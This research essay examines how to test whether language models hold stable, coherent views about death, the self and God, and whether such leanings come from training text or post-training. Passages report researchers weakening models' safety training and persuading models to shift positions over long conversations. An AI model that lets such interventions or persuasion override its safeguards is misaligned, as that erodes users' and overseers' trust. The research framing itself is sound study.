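This looks like a contradiction. If *P* is "the self survives", then to deny *P* is to assert ¬*P*, which is the second answer, and he denies that too. On one common reading, he refuses to assert any of the four answers, without asserting their opposites, because they all assume a self with a nature of its own. On this reading he is no more inconsistent than someone who has never smoked and won't answer "yes" or "no" when asked whether he has stopped. Other interpreters think he really does accept some contradictions.

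Adding "neither" to the options would not accommodate Nagarjuna, because he rejects that answer too. The usual procedures would lose his reply. Lopez-Sola and colleagues discarded replies that their program could not read and asked the question again, up to eight times. This is sensible for garbled output, but it probably would also have discarded a reply that rejected the question in ordinary prose.

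Ubuntu, a tradition of southern Africa, raises a different difficulty. A well-known saying in the region's Nguni languages is that a person is a person through other persons. Philosophers disagree about how literally to take it. On a strong reading, relationships make someone a person in the first place. The Nigerian philosopher Ifeanyi Menkiti, writing about African thought more generally, argued that people become persons by degrees, as they gain a place in a community and take on duties there. The Ghanaian philosopher Kwame Gyekye objected that this gives the community too much power over who counts as a person.

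The Kenyan scholar John Mbiti described the recently dead in many African societies as the "living-dead", who still belong to their families as long as someone alive remembers them by name. Combined with the strong reading of Ubuntu, this suggests an account in which the dead can remain persons because their relationships continue. On this account, a grandmother's survival depends partly on what her grandchildren do, and she may survive more fully in one decade than in another. This doesn't fit the original question, which assumes that survival either happens to a single self or doesn't.

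This also affects how to read the models' unanimous answer that people are interdependent. The option they chose describes individuals as "distinct yet fundamentally connected". Someone who accepts the strong reading of Ubuntu might object that this option starts with separate individuals and then connects them. The question of whether the individual or the community should come first has the same flaw, because it assumes their interests are distinguishable. A model could give the most communal answer available to both questions, and those answers could still assume that individuals are separate.

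### A question more traditions can answer

A better item would drop "the self" and let the respondent challenge a statement as well as accept or deny it. It might read as follows:

A model can be asked what, if anything, continues when someone dies. It can be asked to mark each statement "true", "false", "I don't know" or "this assumes something I reject", and to explain its answer.

1. Nothing continues except remains, memories and the effects of the person's life.
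2. A soul or self that belonged to this person continues.
3. This life gives rise to another, but no soul or self passes between them.
4. Ultimately there is one reality, which does not die, and there was never a separate person.
5. The dead person, and not only the memory of them, stays part of a community through relationships with the living.

The table shows how followers of the different positions might answer.

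| Position | "Does the self survive death?" | Rewritten item |
|---|---|---|
| Humanist | No | 1 is true |
| Catholic | Yes | 2 is true |
| Theravada Buddhist | No, or objects to "the self" | 3 is true |
| Advaitin | Yes, meaning brahman | 4 is true |
| Nagarjuna | Rejects yes, no, both and neither | Each statement assumes something he rejects |
| Ubuntu, on the strong reading | Yes, in a sense | 5 is true |

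The new question separates the Catholic, the Advaitin and the follower of Ubuntu, whom the old one grouped together. Statement 5 needs its awkward clause about memory because humanists often say that the dead live on in the memories of others. Without it, they could choose the same statement as someone who thinks the dead are still members of the family. The explanations matter too, because Advaitins and Nagarjuna might each give one answer for ordinary purposes and another for what is ultimately the case. Advaitins accept rebirth as part of everyday reality, and Nagarjuna would probably accept statement 3 in everyday terms.

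The new item has problems too. No human population has answered it, so a researcher would have nothing to compare a model's answers with. The list of statements could also influence the answer. A model that would never have mentioned rebirth might recognise statement 3 as the Buddhist option and mark it true because its training favours polite answers. The researcher should therefore first ask "What happens when someone dies?" with no options, and use the list only in a separate conversation. The wording still assumes that there are persons, that they die one at a time, and that their deaths are what needs explaining. The researcher should try the item on a few monks, priests and humanists before giving it to any model. If a monk and a humanist mark the same statements true, the item needs rewriting again.

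## Finding out whether the lean comes from the training text or from later training

Suppose an assessor puts the rewritten question about death to a model 200 times, in several wordings, and nearly every time the model marks as true the statement that nothing continues except remains, memories and effects. This is a lean towards naturalism, but the replies don't reveal its cause. Naturalists may have written most of the relevant training text, or post-training may have moved the model away from religious answers it would otherwise have given. The cause matters to anyone who wants to change the model, because adding Buddhist texts to the corpus would achieve little if post-training then suppressed what the model had learned from them.

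### What the corpus contains

Much of a typical corpus comes from the web, often through Common Crawl, a non-profit foundation that copies billions of web pages and gives the copies away. About 46 per cent of these pages are in English. W3Techs' *Historical yearly trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* counts websites instead of pages, and puts English at 49.6 per cent in February 2026, followed by Spanish and German at 6.0 per cent each. Such figures are rough, since the same table shows German falling from 6.0 per cent in 2019 to 2.0 in 2022 and returning to 6.0 in 2026, which probably reflects changes in the counting more than in what Germans publish.

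Most languages have far smaller shares. Keenable's *About 1.7 billion people speak a language that gets less than 0.1%* uses Common Crawl's language table and lists 122 languages that each have less than 0.1 per cent of the pages. The 1.7 billion in the title is only an estimate, because the list has speaker numbers for just seven of these languages. Skrenta (2026) writes in *Q2 2026 Update* that the foundation is working on language identification and on support for under-represented languages.

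A language's share is also a poor measure of a tradition's share. For Common Crawl's statistics, a detection program assigns each page one main language. An English translation of Nagasena's dialogue, a Kenyan parish newsletter in English and an Ohio atheist's blog therefore all count as English. Sorting pages by place helps only a little, because Common Crawl can assign country-specific web addresses to a continent but not addresses ending in .com.

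Developers then choose from this material, and their choices can matter more than the web's own imbalance. Johnson, Dias Duran and colleagues (2026), in *The ghost in the machine speaks with an American accent*, report that 93 per cent of the training data for OpenAI's GPT-3 was in English, while English made up about 45 per cent of the web. The data had roughly 181 billion English words and 190 million Chinese ones, although Mandarin has more than twice as many native speakers as English. A common filter scores each page by how closely it resembles text the developer considers good, such as encyclopedia articles, and drops low-scoring pages. A village preacher's transcribed sermons might score badly because of their style, regardless of what they taught.

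Duplication also changes the proportions of the training text. If a passage appears on 1,000 pages, the model trains on it 1,000 times unless the developer removes the copies. People copy scripture far more often than commentary, so removing duplicates reduces the weight of a religion's founding texts relative to its later commentary.

Some traditions hardly reach a model's training text. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes a corpus of 54 billion tokens of English from 1700 to 1913. Almost 98 per cent of it comes from books in Harvard's libraries, and 0.07 per cent comes from the records of the Old Bailey, London's criminal court, where clerks wrote down what ordinary people said. A belief that people handed on by speech, song or ritual could get into such a corpus only if somebody wrote it down, somebody printed it and a library kept it.

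The people who wrote about a tradition were often outsiders. A missionary's book about southern African religion and a grandmother's instructions for honouring the dead both concern the same tradition, but only the grandmother speaks as a member of it. The missionary may describe a practice accurately and still call it superstition throughout. A model trained on his book learns what the practice is, and also learns that writing about it is usually dismissive. To find out how common this is, an assessor would have to read a sample of the training passages and record who is speaking in each.

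### How proportions become defaults

A simple formula shows how the make-up of a corpus can produce a default answer. Let *x* be the prompt, *a* an answer and *t* a tradition. Then

P(*a* | *x*) = Σₜ *w*(*t* | *x*) × P(*a* | *t*, *x*)

Here *w*(*t* | *x*) is the weight of tradition *t* given the prompt *x*, or roughly how strongly the prompt suggests that the writer is from that tradition. The other factor is the chance that a writer from that tradition would give the answer. The sum of the products over all traditions is the chance that the model gives the answer.

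Suppose the prompt is "Does anything of a person continue after death?" and the only possible answers are "yes" and "no". Let the weights be 0.60 for naturalist text, 0.25 for Catholic text and 0.15 for Buddhist text, and let the chances of "no" be 0.9, 0.1 and 0.2. The chance that the model answers "no" is

0.60 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 + 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.595

Sampling can then enlarge this majority. At a temperature of 0.5, the chance of "no" becomes 0.595² / (0.595² + 0.405²), or about 0.68. If the procedure always takes the most likely answer, the chance is 1, even though two-fifths of the writers' answers were "yes".

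The weights depend on the prompt, so they are not the same as shares of the corpus. If the user mentions that she has been saying the rosary for her mother, the weights might become 0.10, 0.85 and 0.05, and the chance of "no" falls to 0.185. A rare tradition can dominate if the prompt uses its vocabulary. If Tibetan Buddhists wrote 5 per cent of a corpus and used the phrase "intermediate state" 100 times per million words, while everyone else used it once per million, the weight of the Tibetan text after that phrase would be 0.05 × 100 / (0.05 × 100 + 0.95 × 1), or about 0.84. Corpus shares matter most for the plainest questions, which researchers use to find a default.

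The example simplifies a great deal. A language model has no list of traditions with a weight beside each, many texts belong to several traditions or none, and people rarely answer a question about death in one word. The temperature applies to each token in turn, so its effect on a whole paragraph is harder to calculate. Post-training could also make the model speak as a naturalist more often, or it could leave the traditions' weights unchanged and make even the model's Catholic voice more hesitant. Either change could raise the probability of "no" from 0.595 to 0.75, and the default answers would look the same.

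Still, there is some evidence that models can reproduce the most common kind of text in their training data even when the task calls for another kind. *Chronologic* (2026), a test of how well models represent the past, includes tasks in which a model must recognise what a writer of an earlier period wrote. Models trained mostly on recent text sometimes did worse than random guessing, because they assigned a higher probability to a modern answer than to the authentic one. Further training on text from the period greatly improved a small Qwen model's results.

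### A model with an older corpus

If the corpus shapes the lean, a model with a very different corpus should lean differently. Talkie, the exception on *The Economist*'s cultural map, is such a model. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford trained it on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and case law (*Introducing talkie*, 2026). They stopped at the end of 1930 because later works are still under copyright in the United States.

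*More biases of AI models* (Why Evolution Is True, 2026), a blog post that quotes the magazine at length, gives some of Talkie's answers. Talkie rated God as extremely important, described itself as "very proud to be a citizen of Great Britain", and gave answers that favored law and order more strongly than those of any leading model in the test. Someone who had read only the books and newspapers of 1930 might well answer like this. Even with its old training text, though, Talkie's answers were less traditional than those of Latin American and African countries today.

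Talkie's chat version is an imperfect test of the corpus's influence because its post-training used modern models. Levine and colleagues first trained it on examples from etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides, cookbooks and encyclopedias of the period. Then they had Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge how well Talkie followed instructions, and trained Talkie on those judgements. Finally, they trained it on conversations between Talkie and Claude Opus 4.6. They admit that this inevitably made its behaviour less true to its period. After the process, a smaller version wrote in numbered lists like a modern website. If this training also affected Talkie's values, it probably made them more modern, so the corpus may have a stronger effect than the published answers suggest.

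Some later text also got into the corpus. The smaller version could name the president in 1936 and some of his laws, and the larger one can give some facts about the Second World War and the division of Germany.

A better test would use the base model, which has had no post-training. Levine and colleagues built a "modern twin" for such tests, with the same design and the same amount of computation, but trained it on web text. talkie-lm's *talkie 13b*, the models' download page, describes the twin as suited to controlled comparisons. The team's own comparisons cover language, arithmetic, general knowledge and programming. An assessor could give both base models the ten questions behind the cultural map, or the question about death, and any difference would have to come from the training text.

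A difference between the models could come from something other than the date of their text. One corpus is mostly print and the other is web pages, and the software used to scan print from 1930 makes many mistakes. Levine and colleagues found that a model learns only 30 per cent as efficiently from such scans as from human transcriptions, or about 70 per cent after some simple cleaning. Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026), in *Time Machine Experiments*, warn that no available model differs from a historical one in its cut-off date alone. In their experiment, 240 people tried to predict the moral judgements of either Talkie or GPT-5.5. Those who worked with Talkie became less inclined to think that people in the past were more moral than people today. Talkie and GPT-5.5 differ in size and post-training as well as in corpus, so the result can't show which of these made Talkie's judgements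 distinctive. Yakura and colleagues also stress that Talkie doesn't show what people in 1930 believed; most of them never published anything.

Luo and colleagues tried to keep modern assumptions out of post-training as well. They trained a smaller model, TypewriterLM, on their corpus from before 1914, then taught it to answer questions with replies built from passages in books from the same period. A checking program rejected any reply containing a word not in the source passage, apart from common words such as "the". A version of TypewriterLM wrote most of the questions, after learning from 1,000 written by Claude Opus. This design removes one source of modern influence, but it can't make post-training neutral. The example conversations include catechisms, in which the answers are religious doctrine, and dialogues by Lucian, an ancient satirist who mocked the gods.

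### GPT-3 before it became an assistant

Researchers can also study a model that has had little post-training. Johnson and colleagues did so between June and October 2021, when OpenAI gave them early access to GPT-3. They chose laws, speeches and philosophical works whose values differ from those most common in the United States, and asked the model to summarise each one, usually six times if the text was in English.

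One of their texts was a passage from Australia's 1996 firearms rules, which calls owning a gun a privilege that depends on public safety. The GPT-3 summary they print contains a warning that the government would eventually take away everybody's guns and leave Australians unable to defend themselves, and a call for them to lobby their representatives against the bill. GPT-3 also turned a feminist argument by Simone de Beauvoir into dating advice that assumed men and women have fixed natures, and Angela Merkel's appeal on behalf of refugees into a case for controlling immigration. It preserved the values in documents from the United Nations and UNESCO much better.

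Some details in GPT-3's firearms summary seem to come from other writing about the Australian reforms rather than from the passage it had to summarise. The summary mentions a ban on semi-automatic rifles and a duty to prove a "genuine reason" for owning a gun, which were parts of the reforms but were not in the passage. Much of that other writing was probably by opponents of the reforms.

Since post-training had hardly begun, the corpus is the most likely source of these changes, but the prompt may have made them worse. One of the two templates was "TL;DR" ("too long; didn't read"), which people on internet forums write before a blunt summary of their own post. That prompt gives extra weight to forum text, where a complaint about gun control is more likely than in a legal digest. The researchers could have checked this with a more formal phrase, such as "In summary". The United Nations documents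 may have survived better because their wording is a compromise between many countries, as Johnson and colleagues suggest, or because many websites reproduce them and the model already knew them.

Johnson and colleagues call their examples illustrative and do not estimate how often the changes happen. They looked for texts likely to produce such changes, and they treat a change in even one of six summaries as significant. OpenAI was also adding filters and updating the model without notice during the study, so nobody can repeat the experiment. The examples show that a model can lean without much post-training, but not how much of a 2026 model's lean comes from the training text.

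### The same model before and after post-training

When a developer releases both the base model and the finished assistant, researchers can hold the corpus fixed and look at what post-training changed. Lopez-Sola and colleagues did this with Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, using the Primals Inventory, the questionnaire on whether the world is good, safe, enticing and alive. Meta made the assistant, Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, by training the base model on sample replies and people's preferences between replies.

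The base model scored within the human range on Good, Safe and Alive, and just below it on Enticing. The assistant scored significantly lower than the base model on Good, Safe and Alive, putting it below the human range and close to the eight commercial models. The two did not differ on Enticing. The researchers suggest that a model that learns to look for harm in many kinds of request may come to represent the world as less safe. They add that they can't tell from one pair of models which part of Meta's post-training was responsible.

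The base model might also have scored like a human because it had no view and picked among the six answers at random, which would average 2.5 on every scale. If the human range means one standard deviation on either side of the average, it runs from 1.97 to 3.79 for Safe and from 1.86 to 4.16 for Alive, so 2.5 falls inside both. The range starts at 2.62 for Good, which random answers would narrowly miss, and at 3.06 for Enticing. This is close to the pattern Lopez-Sola and colleagues found. The base model's answers also varied more than the assistant's, so the researchers gave it the questionnaire 20 times instead of 10. If the base model was answering partly at random, post-training would have given the model a gloomy outlook where there had been none, rather than taking away a cheerful one. Checking whether the base model disagreed with the opposites of the statements it agreed with would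 help settle this.

The questions were also formatted differently. A base model isn't trained on the chat format, so the researchers put each statement in a plain transcript of a user talking to an assistant. This gives the model an assistant character to imitate, since the web has plenty of text about how assistants talk.

Kim and colleagues weakened the effect of safety training inside three finished models, one Llama and two from Google's Gemma family, without changing the corpus. The models' average belief in God rose from 4.58 to 4.81 on a scale from 1 to 6. Their average answer on life after death rose from −0.73 to −0.07 on a scale from −1 ("no") to +1 ("yes"), or from about one "yes" in seven answers to nearly one in two. Americans averaged +0.61 on the same scale.

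The models also attributed more of a mind to things other than people, on a scale from 0 to 10.

| Kind of thing | Finished models | With safety training weakened | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 4.04 | 5.59 | 6.25 |
| Mountains, oceans and other natural things | 2.26 | 4.33 | 2.36 |
| Technology | 1.88 | 3.66 | 1.86 |
| Chatbots | 2.41 | 4.39 | 2.57 |

Kim and colleagues describe such changes as restoring human beliefs. That description fits the answers about animals and the afterlife. But in the other three rows, the models started close to the human average and ended up almost two points above it. That initial closeness is partly an effect of averaging. The Llama model gave chatbots 5.65 and the two Gemma models gave them less than 1, so none of the three was near the human figure of 2.57.

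The result for belief in God is the least secure of these. The score rose in the Llama model and the larger Gemma model but stayed at exactly 5.00 in the smaller Gemma model. The researchers also say in one place that the question has six answers and in another that it has four.

The models may simply have become more likely to answer yes. Their belief rose in every supernatural thing they were asked about, including vampires, werewolves and the Loch Ness monster, whereas people who regain their faith in God do not usually start believing in werewolves. However, the models' ratings of human minds did not rise significantly and their accuracy on reasoning tests stayed the same, which counts against this explanation. Adding statements that deny a mind or a soul would help to decide between the two explanations.

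Making the models more inclined to call themselves conscious had a larger effect in the same direction, raising the average for life after death to +0.53. Kim and colleagues think that training models to deny their own consciousness may have also changed their answers about other minds, but they say they have not yet shown that one causes the other. A finished model with weakened safety training also differs from a model that never had the training. So their study is good evidence that safety training is connected to answers about God and the mind, but weaker evidence of what the model would have said without it.

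### Developers, regions and written principles

Companies make their own choices in post-training, so differences between their models might reveal its influence. For *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of Their Creators*, Buyl and colleagues (2026) had models from several regions describe political figures in the six official languages of the United Nations, and analysed how favourable the descriptions were. The moral assessments in the descriptions differed between models from different regions, and also varied with the prompt language when the model was the same. American models differed from one another on progressive values, and Chinese models with an international focus differed from those with a domestic focus. Buyl and colleagues conclude that a model's ideology appears to reflect its creators' worldview.

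The blog's extracts from *The Economist* show a similar spread. Asked whether people who become very rich usually deserve their success, Grok mostly agreed, ChatGPT partly agreed, Claude partly disagreed and DeepSeek disagreed. Comparing these companies' products doesn't isolate the effect of post-training. The companies all train on large amounts of web text, but they filter it differently, translate and generate extra text, and build models of different sizes.

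Two models from one company can also differ more than models from rival companies. On *The Economist*'s map, DeepSeek's R1 was very close to OpenAI's GPT-4o but at the opposite end of the traditional–secular axis from DeepSeek's V4 Flash. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* reports American values in Chinese models, as one would expect if Chinese and American models share much of their training text.

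Some developers write down how they want their models to treat contested worldviews. In the January 2026 version of *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic compares Claude's role to that of a judge, mediator or civil servant, who must serve people across deep moral and political divides. By default, Claude should give balanced information on contested questions and generally not volunteer its opinion on the most heated ones. Anthropic also wants it to avoid false balance and speak plainly where the evidence is clear. In the 2025 versions of its *Model Spec*, OpenAI similarly tells models to assume an objective point of view, leave out personal opinions by default and describe significant views fairly, particularly those supported by reliable evidence.

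These rules are meant to be fair, but a model can't apply them without deciding which questions are contested and what counts as evidence. Catholics and humanists agree that a person's brain stops working at death, so a model may state this plainly. They disagree about the soul, so it should report both views. The answer follows the rules but still sounds naturalist, because it states the naturalist's facts in the model's own voice and attributes Catholic beliefs to Catholics. A Catholic might reply that revelation is evidence too, and neither company's rules can settle that without taking a side on how people come to know things.

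Anthropic's document also comes close to metaphysics when it discusses Claude itself. It notes that many human traditions encourage people to question their ordinary idea of the self or hold it lightly, and suggests that this might help Claude as well. Buddhism is one such tradition, so if Claude gave more Buddhist answers about the self than other models, this passage could be the cause. The training text could be too, and an assessor could not tell which was responsible by reading the document.

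A stated aim can also fail to take effect. Gab, an American far-right social network, presents its model Arya as built on Christian values and conservative principles. Il Post reports that Arya's answers nevertheless often favour progressive positions, and that Grok came out as more conservative in tests by the *Washington Post*. The people whose ratings shape a model may have as much influence as the principles they are supposed to apply. An early OpenAI dataset was meant to steer models by human-rights principles, but Johnson and colleagues note that 74 per cent of its raters were US citizens.

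### Comparisons that separate the causes

The two causes can also interact, so neither accounts for a fixed share of the lean. For example, 60 per cent of replies from a base model trained on web text might state that nothing survives death, compared with 30 per cent from one trained on text from before 1931. After identical post-training, the figures might be 75 and 70 per cent. Post-training would then have added 15 points to the first figure and 40 to the second, reducing the gap between the models from 30 points to 5. Someone who tested only the finished models would conclude that the corpus hardly matters, while someone who tested only the base models would conclude that it matters a lot. Measuring the interaction requires all four figures, which few outsiders can get because most leading developers release neither their base models nor their corpora.

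Lopez-Sola and colleagues recommend working with open projects that publish a copy of the model after each stage of training. Researchers could then see at which stage a score changes, and could train one copy on examples of helpfulness and another on examples of harmlessness. The table shows what each kind of comparison can establish if the questions, wordings, option orders and temperature are kept the same.

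| Comparison | Hold fixed | Vary | Cause it can isolate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie's base model and its modern twin | Design, amount of computation, absence of post-training | Corpus | The corpus as a whole, but not its date apart from its sources and scanning errors |
| Two base models, one without outsiders' writing about a tradition | Everything else in the corpus, design, total amount of text | Who describes the tradition | Text about a tradition as opposed to text from within it |
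| A base model and the assistant made from it | Corpus, starting weights, and the prompt's format as far as possible | All of post-training | Post-training as a whole |
| Copies of one model after each stage of training | Corpus and all earlier stages | One stage | That stage, given what came before it |
| Two assistants from one base model, with and without a written principle | Base model, other examples, raters | The principle | The effect of that principle |
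| A finished model before and after researchers weaken its safety training | Corpus and the rest of post-training | The effect of safety training in the finished model | Which answers depend on that effect, but not what a model without safety training would say |
| Finished models from two companies | Only the test itself | Corpus, filters, size, post-training | None, although it can show that the models differ |

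## Testing whether the answers form a coherent metaphysics

To count as a metaphysics, a model's answers about death, mind and God must be at least somewhat *stable*, and they must be *coherent*. They are stable to the extent that the model gives the same answers when the wording, option order, language, role or conversation changes. They are coherent if the answers to different questions can all be true together and support one another. Tracing each of the model's leanings to its cause would not show whether its answers fit together.

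A model's answers can be stable or coherent without being both. If physicalism is true, everything is physical, so no immaterial soul survives death. Suppose a researcher asks two models, in many separate conversations, how probable physicalism is and how probable it is that an immaterial soul survives death. Model A says 0.8 and 0.4 every time. Its answers are stable but incoherent, because the probabilities of two claims that can't both be true shouldn't add up to more than 1. Model B says 0.9 and 0.05 in half the conversations and 0.1 and 0.85 in the rest. Its answers are coherent within each conversation, but someone who asks twice may get opposite views. If the researcher published only Model B's averages, 0.5 and 0.45, readers would think it was undecided, even though it strongly favored one view in every conversation.

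A test of stability has to allow for how much a model's answers vary when nothing important changes. The models that Lopez-Sola and colleagues surveyed disagreed with themselves on 13 per cent of questions on average, and with one another on 22 per cent. If a model gives its preferred answer to each yes-or-no question with probability *p*, two of its answers to the same question differ with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), so 13 per cent corresponds to a *p* of about 0.93. But the same average could come from a model that never changes its answer to three-quarters of the questions and answers the rest at random. The average can't show whether a model has settled views on most subjects and none on the others.

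### Changing the language

In *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025) tested whether the language of a question changes a model's answer. They put 144 questions from the World Values Survey to models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and other developers, in English and in the languages of ten countries, and scored how close the answers were to those of each country's people. Using the country's own language brought the answers closer in over 82 per cent of 240 comparisons.

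The improvement was usually small. For China, the models' average score rose from 0.812 in English to 0.837 in Chinese, and for Germany it rose from 0.841 to 0.861 in German. The score is based on the Wasserstein distance, so on a question with four options the gain for China equals moving about 7 per cent of the answers by one option. The remaining distance was almost seven times as large. Still, asking in Chinese worked about as well as telling the models in English to pretend to be from China, which raised the average to 0.836.

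Other researchers have found that models' answers still reflect a Western outlook when the questions are translated. Durmus and colleagues translated their questions into Russian, Chinese and Turkish, and one Anthropic model's answers came no closer to those of people who speak these languages. Atari and colleagues got much the same results from ChatGPT in Spanish as in English. These findings are compatible, because a model's answers can move a little closer to those of people in China when the questions are in Chinese and still be closer to those of people in the United States.

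The methods also differ. Durmus and colleagues used the probabilities the model assigned to the answer options, whereas Liu and colleagues asked each model to write a percentage for every option. Asking for percentages in Chinese sounds like asking for a prediction of a Chinese poll. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the models' ability to predict Chinese opinion rather than from the answers they give by default.

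These were questions about values and politics, and metaphysical questions are harder to translate. A Sanskrit version of "Does the self survive death?" would naturally use *ātman*, the word for the self that Advaitins identify with brahman. If a model answered "no" in English and "yes" in Sanskrit, it might be giving consistent answers to two different questions. A fairer test would use a tradition whose members speak both languages. A Catholic fluent in Italian and English has the same beliefs about the soul in both, so a model answering as a Catholic should give the same answers in both. If it did, but its default answers still changed with the language, translation would be a less likely explanation.

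### Changing the role

Lopez-Sola and colleagues gave each of their eight models one-sentence roles as an AI agent, a philosopher, a tax accountant, and a tax accountant who helps clients evade taxes. The philosopher and AI agent roles changed the fewest answers on the worldview survey, and the tax-evasion role changed the most. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused to play the tax-evasion role. Both accountant roles made models more likely to put human interests above those of other living things, although being an accountant doesn't require that view.

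The prompt "You are a philosopher" had its largest effect on answers about ontology. Models became more likely to answer that reality has a spiritual dimension and less likely to answer that nothing exists except everyday matter and energy. Their answers also changed on whether reality is ultimately one and whether intuition is a reliable source of knowledge. But the prompt had no effect on how good, safe, enticing or alive they rated the world.

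This shift is surprising because about half of the philosophers in the PhilPapers Survey were physicalists and only about a fifth were theists. The models may associate the word "philosopher" more with sages and mystics than with university departments. Or the role may have made them read the options more carefully and reject the materialist one because it leaves out numbers. The models had to give reasons for their choices, so a researcher could check which explanation is right by seeing whether those reasons mention numbers or mysticism.

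Some sensitivity to roles is reasonable, because a model told to answer as a Catholic should say what Catholics believe. But philosophers disagree about nearly everything in the survey, so that role doesn't imply particular answers. If telling a model to answer as a philosopher changes what it says exists, then its default view of what exists depends partly on the persona it adopts.

### Changing the conversation

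The earlier parts of a long conversation can change a model's later answers. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models for their positions, had them debate another model for ten rounds, and then asked again. The questions covered 30 moral dilemmas and 30 requests that a model might refuse as unsafe. GPT-5 changed its stated position 54.7 per cent of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4 changed its position 24.9 per cent of the time. When the other model tried to persuade GPT-5 by supplying information, the figure rose to 72.7 per cent.

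Reading can change a model's answers without anyone arguing with it. In another experiment, models read up to 80,000 words by or about political figures and answered 51 political questions before and after. Grok 4 changed 27.2 per cent of its answers and GPT-5 changed 13.5 per cent, generally in the direction of what they had read. Little of GPT-5's change was due to chance, because it changed only 1.7 per cent of its answers to the same questions after doing its own research on the web. There is no similar check for the moral dilemmas. The researchers chose those because models often disagree about them, so GPT-5's answers to them may have been less stable to begin with.

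Changing one's mind after a good argument is a sign of rationality, so stable answers are not always a good sign. To test whether arguments were responsible for the changes, Geng and colleagues blanked out the sentences in six of the texts that were most closely related to each question, up to 200 at a time. The models' answers still changed, and blanking out more sentences did not consistently reduce the effect. The general tone of a book may therefore have mattered more than anything it said about the question. But 200 sentences are a small part of a long book, and a program that looks for similar wording can miss an argument that uses different words.

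None of these questions was metaphysical. Lopez-Sola and colleagues came closer by having two copies of a model talk to each other for 60 messages, without an assigned topic or opposing sides, then giving the worldview survey with the conversation still in the prompt. Across the six models tested, the answers became less likely to explain things by underlying mechanisms and more likely to support the views that nature has some form of consciousness, that all behaviour is determined, and that truth and morality are relative. Four of the six models drifted into the meditative style known as "spiritual bliss" during the conversations. The opening instructions alone had a smaller effect, so the conversation itself made a difference. However, each model took the survey after only one conversation, and a different conversation might have changed its answers in other ways.

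Claude Haiku 4.5 answered all 42 worldview questions when it had no prior conversation, but declined all 42 after talking to a copy of itself. It said the conversation had established that it had no privileged access to the truth about its own nature, and that it would not go back to "performing certainty". A researcher would therefore report a full set of philosophical positions or none, depending on whether the model had the conversation before the test.

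An unstable model may still be coherent. If its answers start affirming that nature is conscious and also stop affirming that only matter and energy exist, it has moved from one outlook to another. If only the answer about nature changes, the model may be repeating a phrase without applying its implications to other answers. To distinguish these cases, researchers have to compare answers to related questions under the same conditions.

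### Probabilities that cannot all be right

The test is easiest with probabilities. Let *A* be "everything that exists is physical" and *B* be "an immaterial soul survives death". Since they can't both be true, the probability that one or the other is true is the sum of their probabilities, and no probability can be greater than 1. So

P(*A*) + P(*B*) ≤ 1

Model A gave 0.8 and 0.4, which add up to 1.2. It would have to lower these figures by a total of at least 0.2 to satisfy the rule, so it is incoherent by at least 0.2. Its incoherence may be greater, because it could break other rules too.

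A bet shows why this is a mistake and not just an odd way of speaking. Someone who thinks *A* has a probability of 0.8 should consider 80 pence a fair price for a ticket that pays £1 if *A* is true. By the same reasoning, 40 pence is a fair price for a ticket on *B*. The two tickets cost £1.20 together, but at most one can pay out, so the buyer loses at least 20 pence whatever the universe is like.

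A researcher could also count answers. Suppose a model says "yes" to physicalism in 80 of 100 conversations and "yes" to the surviving soul in 40 of another 100. The two rates again add up to more than 100%, which is too high for incompatible claims, but this doesn't show that the model would accept both in the same conversation. A question that contains the word "soul" gives more weight to religious text, so the model may answer it as a more religious speaker than it does the question about physicalism.

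Asking both questions in one conversation helps to settle this, especially if the researcher also reverses the order. A model might give physicalism a probability of 0.8 and then the soul 0.1, but when asked about the soul first, give it 0.4 and then physicalism 0.5. Both pairs satisfy the rule. The model can adjust its second answer to fit its first, but its answers don't express a settled view.

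### Building a set of linked questions

One pair of questions can reveal only one kind of mistake, so a proper test needs many pairs with different logical links. The table gives four such pairs, with answers from an imaginary model.

| Link | Statements and the model's probabilities | Rule | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposites | "Something of a person continues after death" (0.35); "Nothing of a person continues after death" (0.60) | The two add up to 1 | 0.05 |
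| Exclusion | "Everything that exists is physical" (0.80); "An immaterial soul survives death" (0.40) | The two add up to 1 or less | 0.20 |
| Implication | "A personal God created the world" (0.30); "At least one god exists" (0.25) | The first is no more probable than the second | 0.05 |
| Added detail | "One life leads to another, and no soul passes between them" (0.25); "One life leads to another" (0.20) | The first is no more probable than the second | 0.05 |

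The statements must be worded so that the logical link between them holds. "Everything is physical" rules out an immaterial soul but not life after death, since some Christian philosophers are physicalists about human beings and expect God to raise the body. A researcher should not treat "all behaviour is determined" and "some behaviour is free" as opposites, because compatibilists can accept both.

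Each question should also specify whether it is about everyday or ultimate reality, since an Advaitin's answer about rebirth depends on which one is meant. The question should allow the answer "this assumes something I reject", which shouldn't count as a probability of zero. People who know each tradition should check the links before any model is tested.

A model can pass most of these tests by answering 0.5 every time, which is consistent on all four pairs in the table. Groups of three or more mutually exclusive statements reveal the problem. For instance, "Nothing of a person continues", "A soul continues" and "There was never a separate person" would total 1.5, when they should total at most 1. Researchers should also report how far a model's answers are from 0.5, since answers further from 0.5 create more chances for inconsistency.

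The size of an error means little without something to compare it with. If repeating a question typically changes the answer by 0.1, the three errors of 0.05 in the table could be noise. Errors can also be compared with random guessing. Two probabilities picked at random between 0 and 1 add up to more than 1 half the time, and the average excess is one-sixth, or about 0.17, if pairs that add up to 1 or less count as zero. An error of 0.2 on the exclusion pair is therefore slightly worse than the average from guessing.

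The most important comparison is with people, who also break these rules. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, most participants thought a woman called Linda was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. Requiring a perfect score before calling a model's answers a metaphysics is therefore too strict. Researchers should ask the same questions of ordinary members of several traditions and of people trained in philosophy or theology. A model that did as well as the ordinary members would be about as coherent as most people who are said to have a worldview.

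The researcher must calculate each person's error before averaging across people. Suppose one person assigns a probability of 0.9 to physicalism and 0.5 to the existence of the soul, and another assigns 0.1 to both. The first person's probabilities add up to 1.4, which exceeds the limit of 1 by 0.4, but the average answers, 0.5 and 0.3, satisfy the rule. A model that made a smaller error than the first person would still look less coherent than people if it were compared with those averages.

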